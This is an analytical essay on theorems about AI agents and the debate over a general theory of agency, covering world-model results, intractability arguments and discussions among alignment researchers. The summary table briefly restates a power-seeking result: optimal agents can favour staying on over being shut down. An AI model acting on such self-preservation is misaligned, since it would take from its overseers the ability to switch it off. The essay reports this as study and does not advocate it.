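$$P(\text{agent achieves }\psi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_\pi P(\pi\text{ achieves }\psi).$$

This is the regret condition. If $\delta$ is 0.2, for example, the agent must succeed at least 80 per cent as often as the best possible policy.

To see how competence can reveal a model, suppose that pulling a lever opens a drawer 70 per cent of the time, and that we offer a robot a bet on ten pulls. The robot wins if it first raises its left arm and the drawer then opens at most $r$ times, or if it first raises its right arm and the drawer then opens more than $r$ times. In ten pulls, the drawer opens six times or fewer 35 per cent of the time, and seven times or fewer 62 per cent of the time. A robot that bets optimally therefore raises its right arm for every $r$ up to 6 and its left arm from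 7 onwards. Somebody who saw only which arm it raised for each $r$ could work out that the drawer opens between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time.

A robot that wrongly acted as though the drawer opened half the time would raise its left arm when $r$ was 5. It would then succeed in 15 per cent of series, whereas raising the other arm would have succeeded in 85 per cent. Its success rate would be 82 per cent lower than the best policy's, so it would fail the regret condition for any $\delta$ below 0.82.

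For an agent that meets the condition with a depth greater than 1, Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With a depth of 101 and a $\delta$ of 0.2, the error in the estimated probability of an event is at most 7.9 percentage points if the true probability is 50 per cent. If the true probability is 1 per cent, the limit is 1.6 points, which is more than the probability itself. So the theorem allows a capable agent to be badly wrong about rare events, which may include the accidents its owners care about most.

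The result does not cover short-sighted agents. Suppose a robot wants only to have the drawer open after its next action, and can pull either our lever or one that never works. It should pull our lever whether that lever works 70 per cent of the time or 5 per cent, so its choice doesn't reveal the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that in general an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for such one-step goals.

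The theorem is more informative than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often summarise as the claim that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in the 1970 theorem is only a deterministic policy, which could take the same action in every state. Their own proof uses a single procedure to recover the probabilities from every agent that meets the conditions, so it does not rely on assigning labels after the fact, as someone could do with the states of a rock.

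The world model that the agent "contains" is still only information. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, and Richens and colleagues make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (2025), makes it easier to imagine that a separate part of the agent does the predicting.

### From twenty states to the internet

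Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random wandering of varying length, then used a simplified version of the procedure to recover the probabilities. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the regret condition, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. The average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which an agent stayed within 4 per cent of the best possible success rate on average. This is good evidence that the conclusion can hold despite some violations of the regret condition, at least in a world with 20 states.

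A language-model agent that browses websites and sends messages for its user violates nearly all the other conditions. It can't unsend an email, so it can't reach every state from every other state. Websites change while it works, it sees only one page at a time, and it usually chooses its words partly at random.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of these obstacles. The theorem still holds for agents that act randomly, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The proof needs this limit because a robot that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would win half its bets, which is at least half as often as the best policy, but its choices would give no information about the drawer. Randomness also loosens the bound. With a depth of 201, a $\delta$ of 0.2 and an event with a probability of 50 per cent, the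 maximum error is 8.7 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for a deterministic agent.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for deterministic agents. For example, we can ask the robot to choose between betting that the drawer will open $r$ times in a row and betting that it will fail to open on a single try. Three openings in a row have a probability of 34 per cent, four have 24 per cent, and one failure has 30 per cent. The best robot therefore bets on the openings when $r$ is 3 and on the failure when $r$ is 4. We can infer from these two choices alone that the drawer opens between 68 and 72 per cent of the time.

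The extension to agents that can't see everything defines goals over the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. After the first choice, the best policy in the proof moves at random until it passes through the right states, which works because there's no time limit. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false, and that an agent whose goals concern only what it observes may not need to know the hidden world. Both caveats may apply to language-model agents, since people judge them mostly by what people can observe and give them limited time.

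The regret condition can also be hard to check. To know that an agent comes within 20 per cent of the best possible success rate, a tester has to know that rate, and calculating it takes an accurate model of the environment. The tester has such a model for a world with 20 states, but nobody has one for the internet, so we can't use the theorem to certify a model extracted from an agent there. We can still test the model's predictions one at a time, by taking an action and observing the result.

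People often omit these conditions when they cite the theorem. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper about language-model agents, cites it as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. The paper also describes world modelling as a missing piece in research on such agents, and trains a language model to simulate the environments they work in. These claims are consistent if today's agents are not yet general enough, or if their world models are hard to access. But then the theorem is not a reason to expect that any particular language model already has a good model of the web.

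The term "world model" makes the confusion worse. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for video generators, learned simulators and many kinds of predictors, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. On that loosest reading every agent has a world model, so saying that an agent has one tells us nothing about it. The theorem, however, rules out an agent that does well on long goals throughout such an environment while its choices are consistent with badly wrong odds for common events.

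### Learning to behave like a person

The third result points the other way. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the computing time needed grows impossibly fast as the problem gets larger. Guerzhoy (2024) sets out and criticises their argument in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*.

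Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of how people behaved in particular situations. Her task is to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that chooses suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance would. The program can meet this standard and still be far from perfect.

The proof shows that if Ingenia had a fast method for her task, it would also solve a problem that computer scientists already believe has no fast solution. That problem is to decide, from a supply of examples that are each a string of bits labeled 0 or 1, whether a short program predicts every label or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. To solve this problem with Ingenia's method, we could give the method the examples and test the program it produces on new ones. If the program clearly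 beat chance, the labels would have to be predictable.

Guerzhoy objects that the proof uses nothing specific to human behaviour. The informal argument is about examples of what people do, but the proof requires a method that works for *any* source of examples that a computer can sample quickly. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels on photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. It would then prove that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although computers learned to do that years ago. The same argument would apply to telling dark images from light ones.

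### One source of examples and all of them

Write $L$ for a fast learning method and $D$ for a source of examples. The proof supports the statement on the left, and the claim about AI needs the one on the right:

$$\forall L\ \exists D:\ L\text{ fails on }D\qquad\qquad \forall L:\ L\text{ fails on }D_{\text{human}}.$$

On the left, each method has some source that defeats it. On the right, one particular source defeats them all.

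Suppose one source lists room temperatures, measured to twenty decimal places, and whether a thermostat switched the heater on. If the temperatures are evenly spread, a learner can estimate the thermostat's threshold from 100 examples and get only about half a per cent of new cases wrong. A second source scrambles each temperature with a secret key and uses the result to determine whether the heater is on. A computer that has the key can produce examples from either source quickly, but the learner would have to break the code to succeed on the second. Requiring a method to work on every source therefore makes its task impossible, even though the ordinary thermostat is easy to learn.

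This is the usual trouble with worst-case results. Guerzhoy compares it to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list, each about yes-or-no facts, can hold at once. No known method is fast on every such list, but if each condition mentions at most two facts, a computer can solve even a long list quickly. Showing that a particular list is hard therefore requires examining that list.

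Van Rooij and colleagues treat quick sampling as a meaningful restriction. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows sources that produce strings no person would ever write. What people say follows grammar, and chess moves follow the rules of chess. Learning methods can exploit such structure, as image networks exploit the structure of photographs, and the no free lunch theorems give no reason to doubt this. Van Rooij and colleagues also present their result as a lower bound, because Ingenia works under better conditions than any real engineer. But it isn't a lower bound, because they made her task harder by requiring success on every source.

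A defender might argue that people can carry out algorithms, including encryption, so some of their behavior may be as hard to learn as the scrambled thermostat. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they work on paper and the examples include their notes, the behavior may be easier to learn. If the examples leave out a secret key, nobody could predict the encrypted message, but that is weak evidence that ordinary conversation is hard to learn.

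Judged by the four questions, the theorem's conditions are clear enough to check, and it still rules out a method guaranteed to learn from any source that a short program can sample quickly. It is not robust, because the proof no longer holds when "every source" is replaced with "sources that resemble human behaviour". Nobody has shown that this narrower problem is hard, and Guerzhoy adds that nobody has shown it is easy. Binz and Schulz's 2026 model CORE learned to reproduce most of the laboratory effects they tested, which is compatible with the theorem but far from learning to act like a person in general.

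### Wording that the results support

| Claim in circulation | Claim that the theorem supports |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI will seek power. | In a finite environment where an optimal agent can reach more final states by staying on than by shutting down, and delay costs it nothing, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour staying on as favour shutting down. |
| Capable agents must have a world model. | If an agent comes within a fixed fraction of the best possible success rate on long sequences of goals, in a finite and unchanging environment where it can always get back to any state, an observer can calculate the probabilities of common events from its choices. |
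| Nobody can build human-like AI by training it on human behaviour. | If certain problems are as hard as computer scientists believe, no fast method can learn from every source of examples that a computer can sample quickly and a short program can predict. |

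## Whether to expect a general theory of agency

Theorems about agents cover few real systems, and people who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) disagree about what to conclude from this. Some expect that a better theory would cover agents in general and want researchers to keep looking for it. Others doubt that such a theory exists.

### Momentum and fitness

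Richard Ngo, who devised the example of the traveller on a wasteful round trip, described the dispute in 2018 by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity. If a 2-kilogram cart moving at 3 metres a second hits a stationary 1-kilogram cart and sticks to it, the pair moves off at 2 metres a second, whatever the carts' shape or material. Evolutionary fitness is roughly the number of descendants an organism can expect to leave. Biology makes little sense without it, but biologists can't write a simple formula that gives an animal's fitness from its basic traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings.

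*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page that maps the debate, credits Ngo with coining "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence is more like momentum. He thought this view makes several other ideas seem natural, such as that there is an ideal way to make decisions, or that contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no visible harm. He didn't claim these ideas were all false. His doubts came mainly from how messy intelligence looks in people, animals and neural networks. He also didn't consider AIXI a simple theory of intelligence, for the same reason he wouldn't call physics a simple theory of biology.

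The post grew out of an argument with a friend. Ngo had said that evolution gave people a jumble of moral intuitions, so he could live with some contradictions among them. His friend replied that this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) and adopting it as an axiom. The friend thought that if Ngo became far more intelligent, a contradiction like that would break his thinking. Ngo thought that a much smarter mind could still be a collection of loosely connected parts, as he thinks human minds are.

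Fitness is actually a less discouraging comparison than it sounds, because biologists do have an exact equation for what happens once they know the fitnesses. Suppose that one strain of bacteria makes up a fraction $p$ of a culture, and leaves $w_1$ descendants for every $w_2$ that a rival strain leaves. Its share of the next generation is

$$p'=\frac{pw_1}{pw_1+(1-p)w_2}.$$

If a strain makes up half of a culture and leaves 8 descendants for every 10 its rival leaves, its share falls to 44 per cent. The same calculation works for anything that reproduces by copying itself. But nobody can calculate the figure of 8 from first principles, and it might be 12 in a warmer dish.

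A general theory of agents could consist of an exact equation whose inputs we have to measure again for each system. Expected utility theory already has roughly this form. The comparison with momentum implies a stronger theory, and it would be right only if agents had a property like mass, which we can measure in one collision and use in every other. Nobody has found such a property so far, and universal intelligence, although it is a single number, can't be computed.

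In a later summary that he preferred to the original post, Ngo said the disagreement was about how much we can learn about the AI systems that worry us from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. The ideal gas law also describes a limiting case, that of a very thin gas, but physicists can calculate or measure how the law's error grows as a real gas moves away from that limit. Nobody has such an estimate for agents, so people on both sides are guessing how far from the limit its conclusions still hold.

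### Occam's razor and tic-tac-toe

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, argues that we should expect a simple theory. In an exchange with Ngo (username ricraz), she grants that any particular mind is complicated, because it has adapted to its hardware, goals and environment, and its design has arbitrary flaws. But she says a theory of intelligence describes the whole space of possible minds. She adds that rationality is in a sense more fundamental than physics, because it is how we find the right theory of physics. By Occam's razor, she argues, something so fundamental should have a simple theory.

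Ngo answered that a tool for understanding something simple need not be simple itself. Mathematics, for example, lets us analyse tic-tac-toe but is much more complex than the game. He admitted that Kosoy would probably find this answer unsatisfactory. Another participant objected that rationality might be fundamental in some sense without having a simple core.

That objection seems right. Occam's razor is a reason to prefer the shorter of two theories that fit the evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that a short one exists. Still, the objection doesn't undermine Kosoy's distinction between one mind and the space of minds. The equation for bacteria is simple even though each bacterium is complex, so the messiness of brains and neural networks is weaker evidence against a general theory than Ngo took it to be.

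Rohin Shah doubted that a general theory of agency would help even if somebody found one. *Something like realism about rationality* sets out his case as three premises. The first is that relatively imprecise theories are very hard to use for building things two or more levels of abstraction above them. The second is that real AI systems with general intelligence would be at least two levels above a mathematical theory of rational agents. The third is that mathematical theories of rational agents will always be relatively imprecise.

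Computers show why precision matters here. A programmer can ignore transistors because they almost never do anything unexpected. If a design depends on 20 parts and a theory predicts each of them correctly 90 per cent of the time, it gets all 20 right only 12 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent for each part, it gets all of them right 99.8 per cent of the time. (This assumes that the errors are independent.)

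Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early work on such theories, thinks that talk of modelling agency "exactly" conflates two aims. One is to develop a theory precise enough to build agents from the ground up. The other is to predict roughly what any AI system will do, including one trained without the theory. Demski expects progress on the first aim to help with the second, even if the predictions stay rough.

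Other participants disliked the framing too, and the wiki page's title starts with "something like" because they don't agree on what the dispute is about. The page's author suspects that Ngo doubted whether there is a theory to discover, and that Shah doubted that having one would make AI safer. A beautiful theorem about agents would be evidence against Ngo's doubt, but countering Shah's would require a successful prediction about a trained system.

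### Laws and tools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, thinks many people misunderstand what a theory of rationality is for. In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (Yudkowsky, 2018), he discusses a Twitter argument in which David Chapman accused rationalists of believing in "one weird trick" for correct thinking. Julia Galef replied that one standard is correct in theory, but no single rule can match it in practice. Chapman answered that rationality is a bag of tricks that suit different situations, much as Gigerenzer describes human judgement.

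Yudkowsky sides mostly with Galef and illustrates the point with a maze. Every solvable maze has a shortest path through it. Someone without a map may still do best to keep one hand on the left wall, because if they let go even once, they might end up circling a separate island of walls. Knowing that a shortest path exists doesn't help them choose a route, but it does show that there is room to improve, which might inspire someone to write an app that maps mazes.

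According to Yudkowsky, laws of this kind are facts, and advice follows from them only with extra premises. If the direct route from A to C is 50 metres and the route through B is 70, the direct route is shorter whatever anyone wants. But it is the wrong choice for someone in a wheelchair if it has stairs, and the longer route can be faster, since a cyclist doing 5 metres a second on it takes 14 seconds while a walker on the direct route takes about 36. The *law thinking* page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, compares laws to physics and approximations to engineering.

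Bayes' rule is one of his laws, and we can check it with the lawn sprinkler example. After a falling barometer, the probability of rain was about 73 per cent. We can score a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who says 73 per cent averages −0.59, compared with −0.70 for 90 per cent and −0.62 for 60 per cent. Whatever method the forecaster uses, 73 per cent gives the highest average score, as long as the rain and the barometer have the frequencies we assumed.

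He makes the same claim for coherence theorems, which connect consistent choices with avoiding needless losses. An agent that is incoherent in a particular way must be following a strategy that does worse than some alternative. He compares this to the limit on heat engines, which holds whether or not an engineer finds it useful to think about.

The distinction between laws and advice answers the complaint that nobody can calculate the ideal, but it doesn't show that every proposed law holds. The owner of the Fabergé egg breaks one of the axioms behind expected utility, yet her rule about options she has turned down protects her from needless losses when she can foresee the choices ahead. She is a counterexample to the law as Yudkowsky states it, so the law needs more conditions, just as Pythagoras's theorem needs a flat surface.

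Yudkowsky acknowledges the other side's worries that people may start to treat their current rule of thumb as the ideal, or forget the premises that connect the law to the advice. In one of his examples, a trader assumes that mortgage-backed securities vary independently because this makes the mathematics neater, proves that the safest ones will almost never default, and bankrupts the firm. He accepts that this sometimes happens but does not think it is a reason to give up on laws.

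### What utility theory has predicted

The two sides argued directly in 2021, when Ngo and Yudkowsky held a long written conversation about advances in AI. They began with recursive self-improvement, an older idea of Yudkowsky's in which an AI system gets better at making itself better. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had relied on this abstraction too much, because deep learning had produced powerful systems without such self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied that he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject matter. He said it was right about what happens once an AI system is capable enough, but that researchers had got surprisingly far just by using more computing power.

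Ngo pointed out that an argument about the future also assumes that nothing else will make its subject less relevant. If that assumption is false, the whole argument is wrong, even if the abstraction is fine. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he had learned to state such assumptions out loud. This exchange is especially useful because it distinguishes whether a theory is true from whether it will determine what happens. Newton's theory correctly describes a falling apple, but predicting where the apple will land also requires assuming that nobody will catch it.

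They then turned to whether expected utility is a deep theory. Ngo said that deep theories tend to succeed where nobody expected them to, and he asked what successful predictions this one had made in advance. Yudkowsky answered that people want some things more than others, think some outcomes more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. If a regulation stops someone from making money, he said, they will look for a way round it. He also offered the Apollo programme as evidence, because minds that evolution shaped for running around the savanna could also get people to the Moon.

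Ngo objected that everybody knew these things already. Yudkowsky compared this to dismissing evolutionary psychology because its most obvious success, that people enjoy sex, is common sense. He said that creatures could instead have most enjoyed rolling down hills. That is a fair point about evolution, but Ngo added that evolutionary theory has also made many new predictions, and that people have misapplied it so often that it is hard to judge a new application without new predictions.

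Probability theory was another test case. Ngo said that it had made novel predictions through the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities follows a bell curve almost regardless of what the quantities are. For example, the theorem gives about a 96 per cent chance of 40 to 60 heads in 100 coin tosses. Yudkowsky replied that he could then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for expected utility theory. He thought this would be too easy, and beside the point, because it wouldn't show that such calculations take place inside advanced AI systems. He was right about that, and the same reasoning applies to his everyday examples. They show that the theory can describe much of what people do, but not what a different kind of machine will contain.

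His one prediction about machines was that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and on the paths that lead to them, and use roughly the product of the two to decide between conflicting plans. This is a claim about the network's parts as well as its behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fits the answers of larger language models better than those of smaller ones. This is weak evidence for the prediction, since answers to a questionnaire don't show how a model plans.

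Yudkowsky did not consider the theory as certain as thermodynamics. If it were, he said, he would tell people that they had designed a perpetual motion machine and end the debate. He thought that researchers had only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans, and had to reason from those as well as they could. The moderator, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, suggested that the two men differed over what conclusions one is "licensed to draw from what sorts of observations".

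In the discussion afterwards, John Wentworth offered the kind of prediction that Ngo had asked for. Suppose a bacterium can turn chemical A into chemical B using one unit of energy, and turn B back into A using none. A cell that did both at once would waste energy. Wentworth predicted that at any moment we can assign values to a cell's chemicals such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

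| | Value of A | Value of B | A + energy → B | B → A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is scarce | 2 | 4 | runs (3 in, 4 out) | suppressed (4 in, 2 out) |
| A is scarce | 4 | 2 | suppressed (5 in, 2 out) | runs (2 in, 4 out) |

With energy valued at 1, no values for A and B would fit a cell that ran both reactions, because B would have to be worth at least one unit more than A and also no more than A.

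Wentworth had seen no experiments on this, so it was a real advance prediction. He expected occasional exceptions, in which the cell was getting some benefit that the model left out. A critic worried that this protected the theory from any failure. Wentworth replied that biologists could then look for the missing benefit, and that finding none would count heavily against expected utility theory. That helps, as long as somebody decides in advance how long to look. Otherwise he could always suppose that a benefit had been missed, just as the dog trainer could always find another drive. Success would also be better evidence about organisms shaped by billions of years of evolution than about a recently trained neural network.

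### Working without experiments

Agent foundations is the field that looks for a mathematical theory of agents. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025), a researcher in the field, tried to explain why he doesn't run experiments. He finds it hard to think how they would be relevant, and compares the question to being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and would be too dangerous to experiment on if they did. He thinks current AI models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand.

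He also thinks AI reverses the usual order of science. Physicists see a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. With AI, we already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and need to work out which phenomena follow. So he believes the answers already follow from what we know, as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms.

Knowing a system's laws often isn't enough to work out its properties, though. Pearson knew the equations for his chemical spots, but he had to run the simulation to learn that the flux across their edges was not a Markov blanket. Since this was necessary for just two chemicals on a grid, it is probably also necessary for a network with billions of parameters.

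Altair's main example is the theory of computation. Mathematicians worked out what computers can and can't do without testing transistors, because the answer doesn't depend on what a computer is made from. Altair says Archimedes couldn't have done this because he lacked the experiences that point towards the right concepts, but people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, could have. More recently, researchers developed much of the theory of quantum computing before the machines existed.

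Altair described Alan Turing as trying to understand computation so that he could build better computers. Commenters pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics, posed by David Hilbert, and that his work on real machines came later. This doesn't weaken Altair's claim that thought was enough, but it means Turing's work isn't a precedent for setting out to solve a practical problem this way.

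Computation is a good precedent for a general theory of agency, but a worrying one in that its theorems concern ideal machines with unlimited memory. For example, no program can work out, for every program that such a machine might run, whether it will ever stop. A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory has finitely many states, so in principle a checker could wait for one to repeat, but this might take $2^{64\text{ billion}}$ steps. The ideal machine is therefore an excellent guide to the laptop, and we can explain why. A theory of ideal agents would need to be a similarly good guide to real agents, and we would need to be able to explain why.

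Mathematicians came to trust the definition of computation because very different definitions turned out to be equivalent. They proved that Turing's imaginary machine and Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, a system for rewriting formulas, can compute exactly the same functions. Definitions of an agent have not converged like that. The tests that Orseau, Kenton, MacDermott and their colleagues proposed give different answers even about whether a thermostat is an agent. Researchers may still find a definition that unites these tests, but for now they can only hope that agency will turn out to be like computation in this way.

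One commenter suggested that agents might be more like complex systems, where people can prove some things but have to observe the rest. An example is Kleiber's law, which states that an animal's energy use grows roughly as its weight to the power of three quarters, so an animal 16 times as heavy as another uses about 8 times the energy. Biologists found the pattern in measurements, and decades later Geoffrey West and colleagues derived it from the branching networks that carry blood and other supplies. The mathematics was valuable, but West and his colleagues needed the measurements to know what to derive.

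### Humans, present models and strings

A long reply to Altair made several objections. The first was that we remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world, such as the geometry Einstein used, and forget the far larger amount that never did. The critic added that for every model that captures a complicated system, many similar ones fail to, and people use experiments to tell them apart.

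Another commenter answered with a list of concepts that people reached largely by thinking, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Galileo's idea of velocity at an instant, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes would consist of an "aperiodic crystal", a molecule with an orderly but non-repeating structure. The commenter added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that nobody takes that as a reason to stop doing them. The critic replied that all these ideas succeeded because scientists later tested them and threw out other ideas that failed.

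Both are right about the history, but about different stages of it. Biologists learned from Schrödinger's reasoning what sort of molecule to look for, but they needed X-rays and chemistry to identify it as DNA and work out its structure. The list supports Altair's choice of what to work on now, but it isn't evidence for a finished theory that nobody has tested.

The critic's other main objection was that two kinds of somewhat agent-like system, humans and current AI models, are already available, and that models are easy to experiment on. The critic saw no reason to trust a theory of agency about the first dangerous AI if it explains nothing about either. Soares himself had written that the first minds people build will probably be a mess of badly connected parts, with no clearly separate goal. The critic wanted agent foundations to establish which aspects of a system's thinking fit the description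 of an agent, and said that this takes data.

A theory can also be correct but too imprecise to use. The critic mentioned algorithms that count as fast in theory because their running time grows slowly, even though their constants are enormous. Suppose one such algorithm takes $10^{30}n$ steps for a list of $n$ items, and a "slow" one takes $2^n$ steps. The slow one is quicker for every list of up to 106 items, and at 100 items a machine doing $10^{18}$ steps a second would need tens of thousands of years or more to run either. Complexity theorists can at least calculate this, but nobody can do the same for a theorem about agents that doesn't state its domain.

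Another commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, whose distinctive effects appear at lengths far too small for experiments to reach. In the commenter's view, agent foundations researchers similarly escape testing by studying ideal superintelligences, and then use humans and existing AI systems only as examples to fit their models to.

Altair called this a misconception. He said he wants a theory of agency that "can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems", not a theory of ideal superintelligence. The commenter answered that the ideal cases were the method, not the goal, and asked to see the predictions. Altair denied that most of the field works that way. In another reply, he said he doesn't yet have a theory that makes strong claims, so there is nothing to check. He had been working on it for a little over three years and wouldn't be surprised if it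 took a few more. He also said that by "experiments" he hadn't meant all contact with reality, since he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match it.

The comparison with string theory is too kind to Altair's theory in one respect, because anyone could test a theory of agency on existing chatbots, while physicists can't build an accelerator powerful enough to see strings. If his theory arrives and its supporters say that it applies only to machines nobody has built, they won't be able to blame a lack of equipment, as string theorists can. The comparison is also unfair, because the theory is unfinished and it is too early to ask Altair for predictions. It is fair to ask what result would make him give up, and he says only that he can imagine finding out whether the theory applies.

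One participant did report a successful prediction. They had expected language models, with no extra training, to be reasonably good at predicting sequences drawn from the distribution behind AIXI's predictor, and the models apparently were. But the participant called the link to AIXI very loose. A model that had only picked up many common patterns from its training text might also do well, so a better test would use sequences for which the two explanations imply different results.

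Ngo said in the same discussion that he had changed his position dramatically and now basically endorsed something very close to the realism he had criticised, though he would have to reread his post to be sure how close. He wanted people to treat sociology, ethics and related fields much more like physics. He also endorsed another commenter's description of a broad existing field that includes Turing on computation, Darwin on evolution and Noam Chomsky on grammar, and Ngo would add game theory to it. That commenter thought it was a mistake to expect one final theory of agents. Ngo therefore seems to have become more optimistic about formal methods without promising a single formula. When someone asked him for a full explanation, he could offer only the closest thing he had written.

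### Whether the field needs evidence at all

Two posts from 2026 discuss whether a field like this could do without evidence altogether. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, which its author describes as incoherent and in the middle of a major revision, begins with the complaint that none of the field's progress makes its goal feel closer. But the failure of people who give up on it doesn't show that the task is impossible. Immanuel Kant tried to show that proofs of God's existence are impossible. He listed every level at which someone could define God and argued that no definition contained enough to support a proof. The post proposes to do the same for agency.

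Computation again provides the model, with four levels:

1. What an ideal machine can compute at all.
2. How the number of steps grows with the size of the problem.
3. What is practical in our universe, where a common rule of thumb is that the steps must not grow faster than some fixed power of the size.
4. What a particular chip or brain does.

The post suggests judging how general a theory of agency is by asking how different a universe could be before the theory stopped working. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would hold in any universe. But the claim that competition pushes AI systems towards satisfying its axioms depends on how companies in our universe choose which systems to keep, and that could change within a decade.

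*Bunk in AF* argues that only two positions on agent foundations (AF) make sense. Either it is possible as a field of concepts and proofs that needs no experiments, or there is no such field. The paper therefore calls the popular middle view, that AF needs more empirical grounding, meaningless. People in either camp can agree that some current work is worthless and that experiments would improve part of it. Those who think the field is possible see the failed attempts of a young field, some of which belong elsewhere, while the others see a pseudo-field with a few parts worth rescuing.

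This argument is persuasive about the mathematics, since an experiment can't make a valid proof more valid. But it overlooks the interpretation, which is the part that alignment researchers need. Computability theory is self-contained, but an engineer applying it to a device still has to check that the device carries out its instructions reliably. A faulty chip would fail that check even though the theorems would still hold. "Agent foundations needs more empirical grounding" makes good sense as a demand for the same kind of check on AI systems.
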